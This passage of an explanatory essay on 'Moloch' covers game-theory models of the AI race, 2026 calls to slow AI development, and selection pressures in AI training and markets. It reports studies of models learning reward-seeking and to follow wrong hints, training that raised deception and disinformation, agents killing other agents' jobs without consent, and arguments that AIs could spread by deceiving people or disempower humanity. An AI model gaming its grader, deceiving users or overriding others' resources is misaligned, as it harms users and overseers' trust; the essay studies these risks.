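| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Pausing is never better |
| 10% | 0 | −9 | −18 | 100% |
| 15% | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 30% | −20 | −27 | −34 | 26% |

The confidence needed is (1 − p)W/(pd). It falls to one half when p is 2W/(2W + d), which here is 2/11, or about 18%. Above that point, pausing is risk-dominant, the term used earlier for the less risky choice in a stag hunt. Between 10% and 18%, an agreement to pause could hold, but two sides that know nothing about each other's intentions should both build.

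The model in the first RAND report has the same gap. Its crossover is where c equals the gain from accelerating alone, which is 16 in the example, but the normal pace becomes the less risky choice only when c is more than twice that gain.

Ash had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster was well above 50%. In this model, that would be true only if a disaster were no worse than winning is good. The post's author points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates. That follows if they also think a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But someone who puts the chance at exactly 10% and thinks a disaster is only nine times as bad would have to be certain that the other side will cooperate.

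To avoid a race, both sides must also put the chance of disaster above the crossover. If one side thinks the chance is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will build whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, does better by building too (−18) than by pausing alone (−26). So a race will start if just one side doubts the danger, even if the other would gladly have paused.

### Assumptions that move the crossover

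Changing the assumptions one at a time, with d still nine times the original W unless stated, gives these results:

| Assumption | Pausing together is an equilibrium above | Pausing is the less risky choice above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 18% |
| Disaster is only as bad as winning is good | 50% | 67% |
| Losing is three times as bad as winning is good | 10% | 25% |
| Winning and losing both matter half as much | 5% | 10% |
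| The other side has an even chance of noticing a lone builder in time to make it an equal race | 5% | 10% |
| Pausing together costs each side a fifth of W in delayed benefits | 12% | 20% |
| A lone builder can take more care, and runs half the risk of a race | 20% | 20% |

How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the crossover, because a side that is sure its rival will pause isn't afraid of losing. But it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will pause. If the loser loses nothing, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, and the chance of disaster is below about 5%, the game is a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to pausing.

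The last row is not a stag hunt, because above 20% a side should pause even if the other builds. Joining in would double the danger to both. The result can be similar if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, because joining the race then adds a second source of danger.

A pause also might not reduce the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If that is right, a pause only postpones the same risk. But they also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. The less a winner can do with its lead, the smaller W is and the lower the crossover.

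The gap between the two sides can also matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the two are almost level and the perceived harm from a catastrophe is low, both race. When the perceived harm is higher they are in a stag hunt, and when it is very high each pauses whatever the other does. But for some combinations of a large gap and moderate perceived harm, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has a good chance of winning even if it pauses, while the laggard thinks it can win only by cutting corners. Reassuring the laggard would not help in that case, because it already expects the leader to pause.

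### Restraint when rivals can respond

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), an early formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. The danger could rise with the number of teams and with how much they disliked a rival winning. Surprisingly, it also rose when the teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting back on safety could put it ahead.

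Information can have the opposite effect if the teams can react. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version of their model with repeated rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. If a country accelerates, its rival accelerates from the next round on. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, and the countries earn the same from ordinary AI at either pace. Accelerating then gives an advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, so the gain of 16 shrinks to 1.6. Restraint can last if the cost c is higher than 1.6.

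*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works this out for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's top speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them, though by less. "Racing" means advancing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research.

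Here is an example with constant risk. Racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and if both pace, by 5%. The outcome depends on the annual risk of disaster when capabilities are ahead of safety:

- Below 5%, the firms race. The extra growth of 5% a year is worth more to them than the risk costs.
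- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm facing a rival that always races would give up 10% a year of its own growth by slowing down, which is more than the risk costs it.
- Above 10%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Pacing still is one.

The game is a stag hunt in the middle range and a deadlock in the lowest, because there the firms earn more when both race than when both pace. The public may see the game very differently, because the firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit. Faster safety research helps. If it moved at 80% of racing speed, the two limits would fall to 2% and 4%, partly because the firms would then give up less growth by pacing.

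The race in this example becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the firms can hide what they are doing for long enough. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. If the firms discount future profits by 30% a year, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 10 months when the annual risk is 6%, about 2.7 years when it is 7.5% and about six years when it is 9%. With longer delays, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each would gain by secretly racing.

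Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. When one country inspects another, inspectors might learn military secrets as well as whether the other side is complying. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

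### People and AI models playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival companies. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the smaller payments from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

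A single round is a deadlock. Its payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The whole race can be a different game. These are the expected totals if each player always makes the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
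| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who are always Unsafe do better than two who are always Safe, so there is no collective failure. A prisoner's dilemma would need a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, so none of the three versions is one on these totals. But real players can switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. Against someone who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds wins the prize with at most a 10% risk of losing it, so there is always some temptation to cheat.

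The main analysis covered 338 participants. Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was only just significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds and earlier events in the race.

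The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis, was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and a simpler version showed a slight association in the opposite direction. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster with superintelligence would harm the loser of the race as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that they would race towards a shared catastrophe.

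AI models differ much more from each other in the same game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven of them in two-player races. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Individual people varied more widely than most of the models, which kept to a few patterns.

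These choices may not reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Choices also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-5-nano was leading in races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described its company's boss as cautious and 63% of the time if the boss was a risk-taker. A company that asked such a model for safety advice might mostly get back the attitude it had written into the prompt.

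### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. You would expect this request from people who think they are in a stag hunt, because they asked for a way to make joint restraint possible, not for any one company to stop alone.

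Company leaders followed on September 12, when Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His proposal included independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*. A few days before Amodei's call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

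Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if it meant growing less.

You would expect such quick agreement if each company had wanted to slow down but was afraid to go first. But the agreement is weak evidence of this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if its rivals slow down, and it loses little by supporting the idea in public. Even companies that would rather race might welcome rules that are harder on newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

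Not everyone wanted a slower pace. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI. Two days after Amodei's call, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

As with the fish farmers, a company's actions when it knows its rivals are holding back would be better evidence than its statements. The test would be whether it delays a finished model while outside evaluators confirm that its rivals are delaying theirs. A refusal to let evaluators see its internal models is harder to interpret, because the company may be planning to cheat or may just be protecting trade secrets.

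### Companies and governments in different games

Companies and governments can agree on the chance of disaster and still be in different games. Suppose both put it at 15% and value winning at 10. A government that counts the harm to its whole population might put its loss from a disaster at 90, which places it in a stag hunt with its rival. A company can't lose more than it has. If it puts its loss at 20, its crossover is at 33%, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma with other companies. Its investors and staff may also leave if it falls behind, which is partly selection pressure.

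These two games need different remedies. A national law with penalties could stop a country's companies from racing each other. No authority can fine both the United States and China, but in a stag hunt they don't need such an authority if each can see that the other is keeping its word.

It could also be the other way round, with company heads who fear a disaster and a government that cares mainly about staying ahead. A government that thinks losing is three times as bad as winning is good would have to be about 77% sure its rival was pausing before it paused too. If it thought losing was only as bad as winning is good, 63% would be enough.

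The game between governments also affects the one between companies. Take two American companies that both put the harm from a disaster at 90 and its chance at 15%. If no one else is in the race, each gets 0 when both pause and −5 from building alone, so they can agree to stop. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a Chinese lab will build superintelligence if they both pause, and that either of them could beat it by continuing. Pausing together is now worth 0.3 × (−22) = −6.6, which is worse than −5. The companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither has become greedier or less worried. They could agree to pause only if they thought the Chinese lab's chance of building it was below about 23%.

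Katzke and Futerman give a similar example for a government. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, the United States will build one, even though it would prefer that neither country did. A Chinese pledge to stop would change that decision only if American officials trusted it enough to put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

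## Finding selection and Malthusian pressure in AI development

The models of the AI race describe companies and governments that weigh the risks and then choose. AI could also harm people without a bad choice or a faulty machine. People usually divide the risks of a technology into accidents and misuse. In a 2019 Lawfare article, AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and setting in which people build and use the technology.

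Their historical example is Europe's railways before 1914, which worked as designed but let armies mobilise so fast that governments felt they had to move first. AI could have a similar effect if it became good at finding hidden nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might fire them early in a crisis, even if the software never made a mistake.

Structural risk covers several mechanisms, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. To find selection in AI development, you have to ask what varies, how it gets copied and what spreads as a result:

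| Level | What varies | How copying happens | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's ways of answering | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely | Whatever goes with a high score |
| Market | AI products | Customers reuse them and developers build on them | Whatever customers keep paying for |
| Firms and states | How many decisions they leave to AI | Rivals imitate them, or they outgrow their rivals | Whatever helps them grow or win |

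Copying is most reliable at the first two levels. Yudkowsky's objection that companies pass on their traits poorly doesn't apply to a trained model, because anyone who has the model's file can copy it exactly.

### Why traits spread during training

In reinforcement learning, a model gives many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the Price equation describes how this training changes any trait of the answers, such as flattery. The change in an answer's probability takes the place of an animal's relative fitness, so a trait becomes more common if training favours the answers that show it. The equation also has a term for change that doesn't come from selection. This term is zero for traits that are visible in the text, because the same answer is equally flattering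 whichever version of the model wrote it.

A trait can therefore spread even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose a weak model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint. It uses the hint half the time and is right in 90% of those cases. Otherwise it does the sum itself and is right in 30% of cases. If each round of training scales the use of each method in proportion to its accuracy, the model uses the hint 75% of the time after one round and 90% after two. If the hint were right only 10% of the time, the model would use it 25% of the time after one round.

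Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment like this on a very small model, rewarding only correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, or 10% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. The equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

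The equation needs the probabilities before and after each step, so it can explain a change but not forecast it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast changes with a replicator equation, using how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how well answers showing it score. The report fits one constant to a single run and compares the predictions with 318 training runs. Changes to the reward accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour.

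The trait that worries safety researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and pursues that instead of the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

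Suppose there is enough computing for 1,000 rounds of training. If all the tasks are of one kind, a habit that suits only those tasks gets practice in all 1,000 rounds. If there are 100 kinds of task, each specialized habit gets only 10 rounds, but reward-seeking, or guessing what the grader will reward, can still be useful in every round. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, also finds that varied training favours reward-seeking if it helps with the tasks on average and carries over from one task to another at least as well as the specialized habits do. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so varied training should favour harmless general skills too.

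The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. It taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right.

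### Competing for customers

Batu El and James Zou looked for selection of this kind in markets in their 2025 paper "Moloch's Bargain". They had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated readers, played by another AI model, picked the versions they preferred, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes the main results:

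| Setting | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The last rise means that disinformation nearly tripled, though a relative increase doesn't show how common it was to begin with.

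The experiment shows selection among messages, because the messages varied, the readers chose and training copied the winners. It is much weaker evidence about competition between sellers, because a monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval might get the same lies. A test of whether competition matters could train some models against rivals and others on ratings from readers who saw only one seller, then compare how much they lied. Alexander's pattern also requires the rivals to catch up. If every seller used a trained model, sales would presumably return to about where they were and customers would read more lies, but the reported gains don't test this.

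Selection can continue after training. In examples from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent for breaking a rule. Which behavior spreads depends on what customers and platforms can see. Suppose honest agents satisfy 80% of their customers and dishonest ones seem to satisfy 95%. If customers catch the deception in 10% of the dishonest agents' apparent successes and drop those agents, 85.5% of dishonest agents get another job, and dishonesty spreads. If customers catch it in 20%, only 76% of dishonest agents get another job, which is less than the 80% for honest agents, so honesty spreads.

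### One agent each or one for everyone

AI agents can also get in each other's way with no selection at all. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. The groups had to share a computing budget, a release deadline for software, a clinic's calendar, or an order or booking. These are the results for two models when the agents in a team could message each other:

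| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

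Scores on the first two tasks are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. The clinic scores are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. On the computing budget task, teams that could not communicate scored far lower still, at 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Some agents fought over the budget. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. But sessions with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Many agents did nothing, which was a bigger problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

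The remedies suggest that much of the loss came from a failure to coordinate and relatively little from conflicting goals. In the software task, Opus 5 agents did about as well as the best teams once they knew the release manager's order of priority, even without a leader. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value, even though each person kept their own agent. If the agents had been in a prisoner's dilemma, knowing the priorities would have given them no reason to let someone else's job go first. Models trained more strongly to serve their own users might behave differently.

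### Three arguments about firms and societies

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He predicted that companies and armies will give AI more freedom because their rivals do, and that developers will build new systems from the ones that succeeded. In his account, systems will succeed partly by being hard to replace, which may involve deceiving people. He expects that after many rounds of this selection, AIs will be selfish in the biological sense of promoting their own spread.

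In a 2024 reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compared AI development to the domestication of animals. Natural selection made wolves dangerous, but breeders selected dogs for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argued that people can likewise choose docile AI systems as long as they decide which ones to copy, but agreed that AIs that reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous.

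The comparison with breeding is a good reason to doubt that selfishness is inevitable, but breeders don't always get what they want. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and the trainers who wanted only correct answers got the model that learned to follow wrong hints. Developers also compete with each other, as breeders do, so one might knowingly sell a less obedient system if customers preferred it.

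In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which companies automate their management one after another. The most automated companies make deals fastest and come to trade mainly with each other, in what Critch calls a production web. By the time people realize that these companies are using up the air, water and land that humans need, nobody can stop them.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the AIs in this story aren't serving their owners. Shareholders need breathable air, so a manager that worked for them would warn them about the danger to it. The story could still happen if the owners faced the same problem as the fish farmers, because closing one plant would cost its owner a lot of money and barely improve the air. But owners with loyal and capable AI advisers should find it easier to agree on rules.

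In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued more broadly that people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without any AI rebelling or seizing power. These systems serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI can do the work, a government that neglects its citizens loses less. Losing influence over one system can also weaken people's influence over the others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them and on media that make those laws popular.

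Oil-dependent countries give this argument some support, since governments that don't need to tax their people often pay less attention to them. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so replacing workers would greatly change where the government gets its money. But Norway, whose institutions were already strong, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Governments also spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and no fighting, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments respect votes partly because ignoring them would provoke strikes and revolts, which would matter less in an automated economy.

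Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the process could run to completion if AIs reliably did what their users intended at little extra cost, because people could then have AI representatives watch over their interests. This objection is strongest for people who start with property or votes that others respect. Someone with neither might have nothing to bargain with, even with a loyal AI adviser.

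These arguments combine several mechanisms:

| Argument | Steps that rest on selection | Steps that rest on choice | Steps that rest on replacing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Systems that are good at spreading become common | Companies and armies give AI more freedom to keep up | People come to depend on AI and lose the skill to take over |
| Critch | Automated companies outgrow slower ones | Owners automate management for higher returns | Companies can produce and trade without people |
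| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that rely less on people outcompete others | Firms, officials and consumers each prefer AI to a person | People lose the bargaining power that their work gave them |

Firms will probably automate because their executives choose to, before selection has much effect. Selection among established firms seems to be weak, and executives can copy a rival long before they face bankruptcy. Selection would matter more if automated firms grew many times faster than the rest. A monopoly could also replace its workers to save money, so automation requires neither competition nor selection.

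### When anyone can copy a worker

Among people, a Malthusian trap takes generations to wipe out a gain in income. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that digital workers could lose such a gain very quickly. His example is the "em", a computer emulation of a particular human brain, which he describes at length in *The Age of Em* (2016).

Suppose employers pay a total of $50,000 an hour for some kind of work, however many workers share it. At first, 1,000 people earn $50 each. Then a company develops a digital worker that is just as good, and anyone can run a copy for $2 an hour. Making another copy is profitable as long as the pay is above $2:

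| Situation | Workers | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | $50 |
| Copies cost $2 an hour to run | 25,000 | $2 |
| Running costs fall to $1 | 50,000 | $1 |
| Copies cost $2, but there are chips for only 10,000 | 10,000 | $5 |
| Copies cost $2, plus a tax of $8 an hour | 5,000 | $10 |

If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become more than 25,000 in 15 weeks. No person could live on $2 an hour, so all the people would have to find other work or another income. People whose jobs the copies couldn't do might earn more than before, because they would have plenty of cheap help.

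When chips are scarce, their owners get the extra $3 an hour. The tax in the last row works like a limit on births. It would raise $40,000 an hour, enough to pay each of the 1,000 displaced people $40. But a country without the tax could undercut one that had it, as in tax competition.

For software that a company owns, "pay" is only the price of its work, and low pay harms the software only if it can have a good or bad life. Ems presumably could, but Hanson thinks they might live quite pleasantly on subsistence wages because a beautiful virtual home would cost almost nothing to simulate. Such comforts resemble Wu's flowers, the luxuries that population growth doesn't use up.

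Nick Bostrom was less hopeful in a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution". He worried that selection would remove even pleasures that used few resources, and perhaps consciousness, if they didn't help a worker compete. An em that spent 10% of its running time on leisure would have to charge $2.22 for an hour's work that a rival with no leisure sold for $2. Leisure would survive if it made the em's work at least 11% better. Rest improves people's work in this way, but nobody knows whether digital minds would need rest. Bostrom proposed a single world authority that could control this evolution, much like Alexander's Gardener.

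### Whether values survive competition among AIs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks Alexander's essay is wrong about the effects of harsh competition. Plankton live in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere and breed up to its limits, but no single species has replaced all the others. Energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so species specialize. When a species becomes very common, its enemies also gain more by specializing in attacking it, much as each type of side-blotched lizard loses its advantage once it becomes common.

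Millidge argues that human values came from competition. Groups whose members cooperated beat groups whose members fought each other, and both affection and anger at cheats helped keep cooperation going. If so, many AIs competing with each other might develop something like kindness or honour for the same reason.

He accepts that this requires the parties to have roughly equal power, chances to gain from trade, and ways to communicate and remember who cheated. Their ability to calculate must also be limited, because a mind that could always work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it would have no use for a rule against betrayal. AIs might fail to meet several of these conditions. Some might be much more powerful than the rest, and others might merge instead of trading.

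Even if AIs meet all the conditions, they may not cooperate with people. Equal power among AIs doesn't give humans any power, and cooperation can harm outsiders. In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised profit margins, but in places with only two stations, margins rose only when both used it. The stations probably competed less, so drivers paid more.

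The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two worries that he thinks Alexander's essay conflates. The first is collective action failure, which all the competitors have a reason to end by agreement. In the second, good values lose because they are a handicap, and the winners don't want to change anything.

People who need AI to do the work may not be at much of a disadvantage. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a guard to protect your children, who does the work but serves your values. People could similarly own AIs that compete on their behalf. Someone who cares about art can also copy the strategy of someone who cares only about power, by saving and investing now and paying for the art later. Christiano calls the idea that people with good values can always keep up in this way the strategy-stealing assumption.

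Carlsmith gives several ways it could fail. An honest agent can't copy a strategy of lying without giving up its honesty, and people who want to protect fragile human bodies have more to defend than their rivals. Agents that don't care what their successors value can build them faster because they skip checking those values. His most extreme example is a "locust", which wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't do the same without destroying what they were competing for.

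A world of many different locusts would be diverse and still contain nothing that people value, so Millidge's plankton example doesn't address this worry. His point about coalitions is a better answer, because everyone who isn't a locust has a reason to unite against the locusts. But they would have to unite in time, and the time they had would depend on how much faster the locusts grew, as with the low-paying newcomer to a market.

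## Deciding when the single label is useful

A good general term lets people predict cases they haven't seen, apply lessons from one case to another and choose a remedy. A doctor who hears "bacterial infection" can do all three. "Moloch" is more like "fever", which is less informative because flu and malaria both cause it and need different drugs, but is still a reason for the doctor to run some tests.

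Suppose several news sites start using misleading headlines to win readers. Someone who knows only that this is Moloch at work can predict that the other sites will follow and that none will gain a lasting advantage. An editor or a regulator would need to know more:

| Mechanism | What to expect next | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Editors switch within weeks, even if they are sure their rivals won't | A fine larger than the gain from misleading readers |
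| Stag hunt | Editors switch only if they expect their rivals to | A shared standard, with a way to see who keeps it |
| Selection | Few editors change, but honest sites lose readers over several years | Rules that also bind new sites |
| Deadlock | All the sites earn more and are content | Pressure from readers or the law, since the sites won't agree to stop |

Alexander's prediction that a sacrificed value is gone forever has not held up well. Alaska's halibut crews got their long season back once boat owners had shares of the catch. Nintil notes that farm subsidies are large in Europe and the United States but not in New Zealand. New Zealand also subsidised its farmers heavily until a new government began abolishing the payments in 1984.

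Lessons carry over between cases that share a mechanism. Robert Gatenby, who helped run the prostate cancer trial described earlier, has compared drug-resistant tumours to crop pests that survive insecticides. Pausing a drug and planting ordinary cotton both keep the vulnerable variants alive, which slows the spread of the resistant ones. The same approach wouldn't help two governments in an arms race, because it only works on populations that reproduce.

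The label is least useful for choosing a remedy. Alexander proposes a superintelligent Gardener for every problem the label covers, but an inspector is enough for fish farms sharing a lake.

### Blame and the links between fields

The best argument for the word "Moloch" is that it stops people from looking for a villain. One reader, commenting on a link to Alexander's essay, wrote that it had changed their view of the world because so much of what is wrong is "the fault of no one". This is useful for understanding the fish farms, where a new owner would soon switch off the filter too.

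Richard Ngo, who criticises the label in his dialogue "Meditations on Mot", accepts that blaming Moloch is better than blaming each other. But he thinks it encourages people to look for one enemy and one decisive blow. Blaming Moloch can also excuse people who had a choice, such as the managers of McWane's dangerous pipe plants.

The essay gave people a reason to read about cancer, school districts and arms races together, which few did, even if economists already had all the concepts, as some critics say. Economists did know that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and biologists had worked out how selection can favour defectors. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was interested enough in the idea to suggest studying it there under a more respectable name.

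The links are less useful if people mean different things by "Moloch". Liv Boeree, who discussed Moloch on Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), has called it the god of negative-sum games. That description would leave out the standard prisoner's dilemma, where all the totals are positive, and the fish farms, whose combined profit falls to zero but never below it. Ngo treats Moloch as the god of coordination failures, which would leave out rats and tumours because neither can make an agreement.

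### Wilberg's single model

Jonah Wilberg tries to give "Moloch" one meaning. In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, he argues that the summaries in Alexander's essay describe the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, not the ordinary one. He concedes that no single model fits all fourteen examples, and treats the rats, capitalism and cancer as the core examples. Alexander returns to the rats and cancer when he argues that competition would not leave even a small part of the universe alone.

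This reading makes the word much more precise. It predicts that cooperation will decline from any mixed starting point, and it explains why persuading a few people won't help. But it excludes many of the cases people use the word for, including arms races between governments that all survive. Capitalism is also a doubtful core example, because selection among established firms seems weak.

In a second post, from December 2025, Wilberg argued that a treaty between two countries or better rules at one AI company would not change the overall direction, because the model covers a whole population and all its dealings. He recommended favouring reforms that help cooperative organizations outgrow their rivals. That is good advice where selection is at work, but a local remedy can still be worth having. For example, the Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer whether or not anyone solves overfishing.

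Wilberg was more hopeful in February 2026. He pointed out that cooperation can survive in the same kind of model if players meet repeatedly, deal mainly with their neighbours or can choose their partners. Decline is then only one possible outcome, and people can sometimes change the conditions that determine which outcome occurs. A reader objected that choosing partners doesn't protect anyone when the harm is global, as with an AI that kills everyone. Wilberg agreed this was a fair point, but thought networks would still have some effect in games with many players.

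### Is failure to coordinate a force?

In Ngo's dialogue, one speaker blames Mot, another Canaanite god, for all the technology we lack. Ngo argues that lacking technology is the normal state, as is lacking coordination. He considers the limited liability company as important an invention as the steam engine. Better institutions require new ideas, years of practical work and protection against people who would misuse them, as dictators have misused appeals to unity.

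He also dislikes the term "coordination failure" because it suggests a sharp line between enough coordination and too little. Using it is like calling any car that can't reach 80 miles an hour a technology failure, even though building a slow car takes a great deal of technology.

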